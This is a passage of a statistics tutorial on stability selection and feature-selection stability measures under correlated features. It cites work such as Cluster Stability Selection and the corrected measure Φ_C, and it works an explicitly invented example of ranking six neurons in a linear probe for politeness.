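Step 2 assumes that the selection method does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them wouldn't change their chances of selection. Exchangeability is doubtful for neurons, because an irrelevant neuron that correlates with a relevant one is more likely to be selected than one that doesn't. Shah and Samworth's bound requires neither assumption, but it applies to features with a low selection probability, whether or not they are irrelevant.

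*Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) tested the bound in simulations. With the limit set to one false selection, lasso made 0.20 on average, but two methods that select features in groups made 1.27 and 4.95. The errors were concentrated in certain kinds of data, with an average of 12.95 false selections in one kind and fewer than 0.01 in three others.

When the assumptions hold, the bound is often too cautious. Melikechi and Miller (2024) note in *Integrated path stability selection* that stability selection often selects very few features because it overestimates the number of false positives. They derive bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter.

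Meinshausen and Bühlmann also tested stability selection on 4,088 genes measured in 115 bacterial samples. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, making the shuffled genes irrelevant. A lasso tuned by cross-validation included 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly. All six stood out when the researchers also varied the penalty on each coefficient at random, a method they call the randomised lasso. In theory, the randomised lasso can find the relevant features even when the irrepresentable condition fails.

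### How near-copies split the vote

Stability selection can miss an important feature if the data contain a near-copy of it. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove this for an example with two near-copies of an important hidden variable and a third, weaker feature. A lasso limited to two features tends to select the weaker feature and one of the near-copies. As the sample size grows, the weaker feature's selection frequency approaches 1, while each near-copy's approaches 1/2. A threshold of 0.6 then keeps only the weaker feature, although either near-copy would predict the label better.

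They solve this by counting a cluster as selected whenever at least one of its members is. In the example, the cluster's selection frequency also approaches 1. The bound on false selections still applies, with clusters in place of features. A weighted average of the members can represent the cluster in later models.

This requires the researcher to define the clusters in advance. Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, avoid that by measuring how closely the features selected in each half can reproduce a given feature. A feature can therefore count as stable even if lasso usually selects a near-copy of it instead. In one simulated dataset with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection kept no features and had a mean squared error of 17.38 on test data, compared with 8 features and 9.20 for the cluster version, and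 12 features and 0.32 for the new method.

Their method also reports several interchangeable sets. In breast cancer data, the correlation is 0.974 between the genes H3F3A and EIF5B, and 0.994 between IL1RN and IAPP. A model could use either gene from each pair, so listing all four combinations describes the evidence better than choosing one.

### Giving credit for close correlates

The usual measures of agreement between folds have the same problem with near-copies. Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*, show that these measures underestimate stability when features are correlated. Suppose that, of six features, 1 and 2 are near-copies, as are 3 and 4, and four runs select {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 4}. Every run has the same information, but the stability measure Φ is 0, the level expected from random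 selection.

Their corrected measure is

Φ_C = 1 − tr(CS) / tr(CΣ₀)

The matrix S contains the variances and covariances, across runs, of whether each feature is selected, and Σ₀ contains the values expected from random selection. C contains the similarity of each pair of features, such as their absolute correlation, with ones on the diagonal. The trace tr(CS) is the sum of the entries of S, each multiplied by the corresponding similarity. If every pair of different features has zero similarity, Φ_C equals Φ.

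In the example, each of the four selected features has a variance of 1/3. Features 1 and 2 never appear together, so their covariance is −1/3, and the same is true of 3 and 4. Each covariance appears twice in S, so if near-copies have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0, tr(CS) = 4 × 1/3 − 4 × 1/3 = 0. Φ_C is therefore 1, which means perfect stability.

The correction can also give badly wrong values. Hamer and Dupont, in *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces*, consider a run that selects one feature from a group of identical copies and another that selects the whole group. They argue that stability should be 1/2 because half of the information in the two runs is the same. With ten copies, Φ_C is −4, and it falls without limit as the group grows. Their own measure matches the features of two runs by similarity and adds up the importance they share, which gives 1/2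 for any group size. Bommert (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, also recommends a measure that treats very similar features as exchangeable.

A high value on any of these measures supports a claim about clusters, but it gives no reason to prefer one near-copy to another.

### Six neurons from start to finish

Suppose a linear regression probe is fitted on 2,000 answers to predict how polite readers find each one from six neurons, A to F. A and B have a correlation of 0.99, all other pairs are uncorrelated, and F is unrelated to politeness. The label and all features have unit standard deviation. The numbers are invented, and the standard deviations across folds are the values theory predicts for five folds.

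| Neuron | Coefficient | Fold SD | Corrected standard error | With ridge | With lasso | Loss of R² if removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.073 | 0.131 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.073 | 0.131 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.001 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.089 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.039 |
| E | 0.17 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.028 |
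| F | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.000 |

By coefficient, the ranking is A, C, D, E, F, B. The near-copy of the top neuron comes last, below pure noise.

The held-out R² is 0.32, and none of 500 shuffles reaches 0.01, so the probe predicts better than chance. The variance inflation factor is 50 for A and B and about 1 for the rest, so A and B form a cluster. Their coefficients differ by 0.36, which is only 1.4 standard errors, and both features have a correlation of 0.40 with the label.

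D ranks above E in all five folds, but the gap is only 1.2 standard errors. F's coefficient is positive in every fold and almost three fold SDs from zero, but only 1.6 standard errors from zero. A researcher who relied on agreement between folds would have accepted both results.

In two disjoint halves of the data, A has coefficients of 0.50 and 0.26, and B has −0.09 and 0.13, but their sum barely changes, at 0.41 and 0.39. D and E also swap ranks between the halves. Ridge ranks C first, while lasso ranks A first and drops B. R² is at least 0.30 in each case, so predictive performance gives little reason to prefer either ranking. The sum for A and B is the largest value under both penalties, at 0.38 with ridge and 0.35 with lasso.

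The researcher then removes A and B together and refits the probe, which lowers R² by 0.158. Removing A alone lowers it by only 0.002 because B replaces A. Shuffling A without refitting would have lowered R² by 2 × 0.38² = 0.29, almost the probe's entire R². The losses for the cluster and the other four neurons add up to 0.31, close to the total R² of 0.32, so there is no sign that they share much information.

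With bootstrap standard errors and Holm's correction, every difference in loss is significant except the one between D and E. The tiers are therefore {A, B}, then C, then {D, E}, then F. Stability selection wouldn't help here, because with six features, q = 4 and π = 0.9, its bound allows 3.3 false selections.

Finally, the researcher collects 2,000 answers on other topics. The losses are now 0.15 for A and B together, 0.08 for C, 0.03 for D, 0.04 for E and zero for F, so the tiers hold, but D and E have changed places again. Because the researcher hasn't changed any neurons inside the network, the report can't claim that the network uses them. The report could say: "In two separate sets of 2,000 answers, a linear probe for politeness lost the most accuracy without neurons A and B together, less without C, and less still without D or E. F made no measurable contribution. We can't rank A against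 B or D against E, and we didn't test whether the network uses these neurons."
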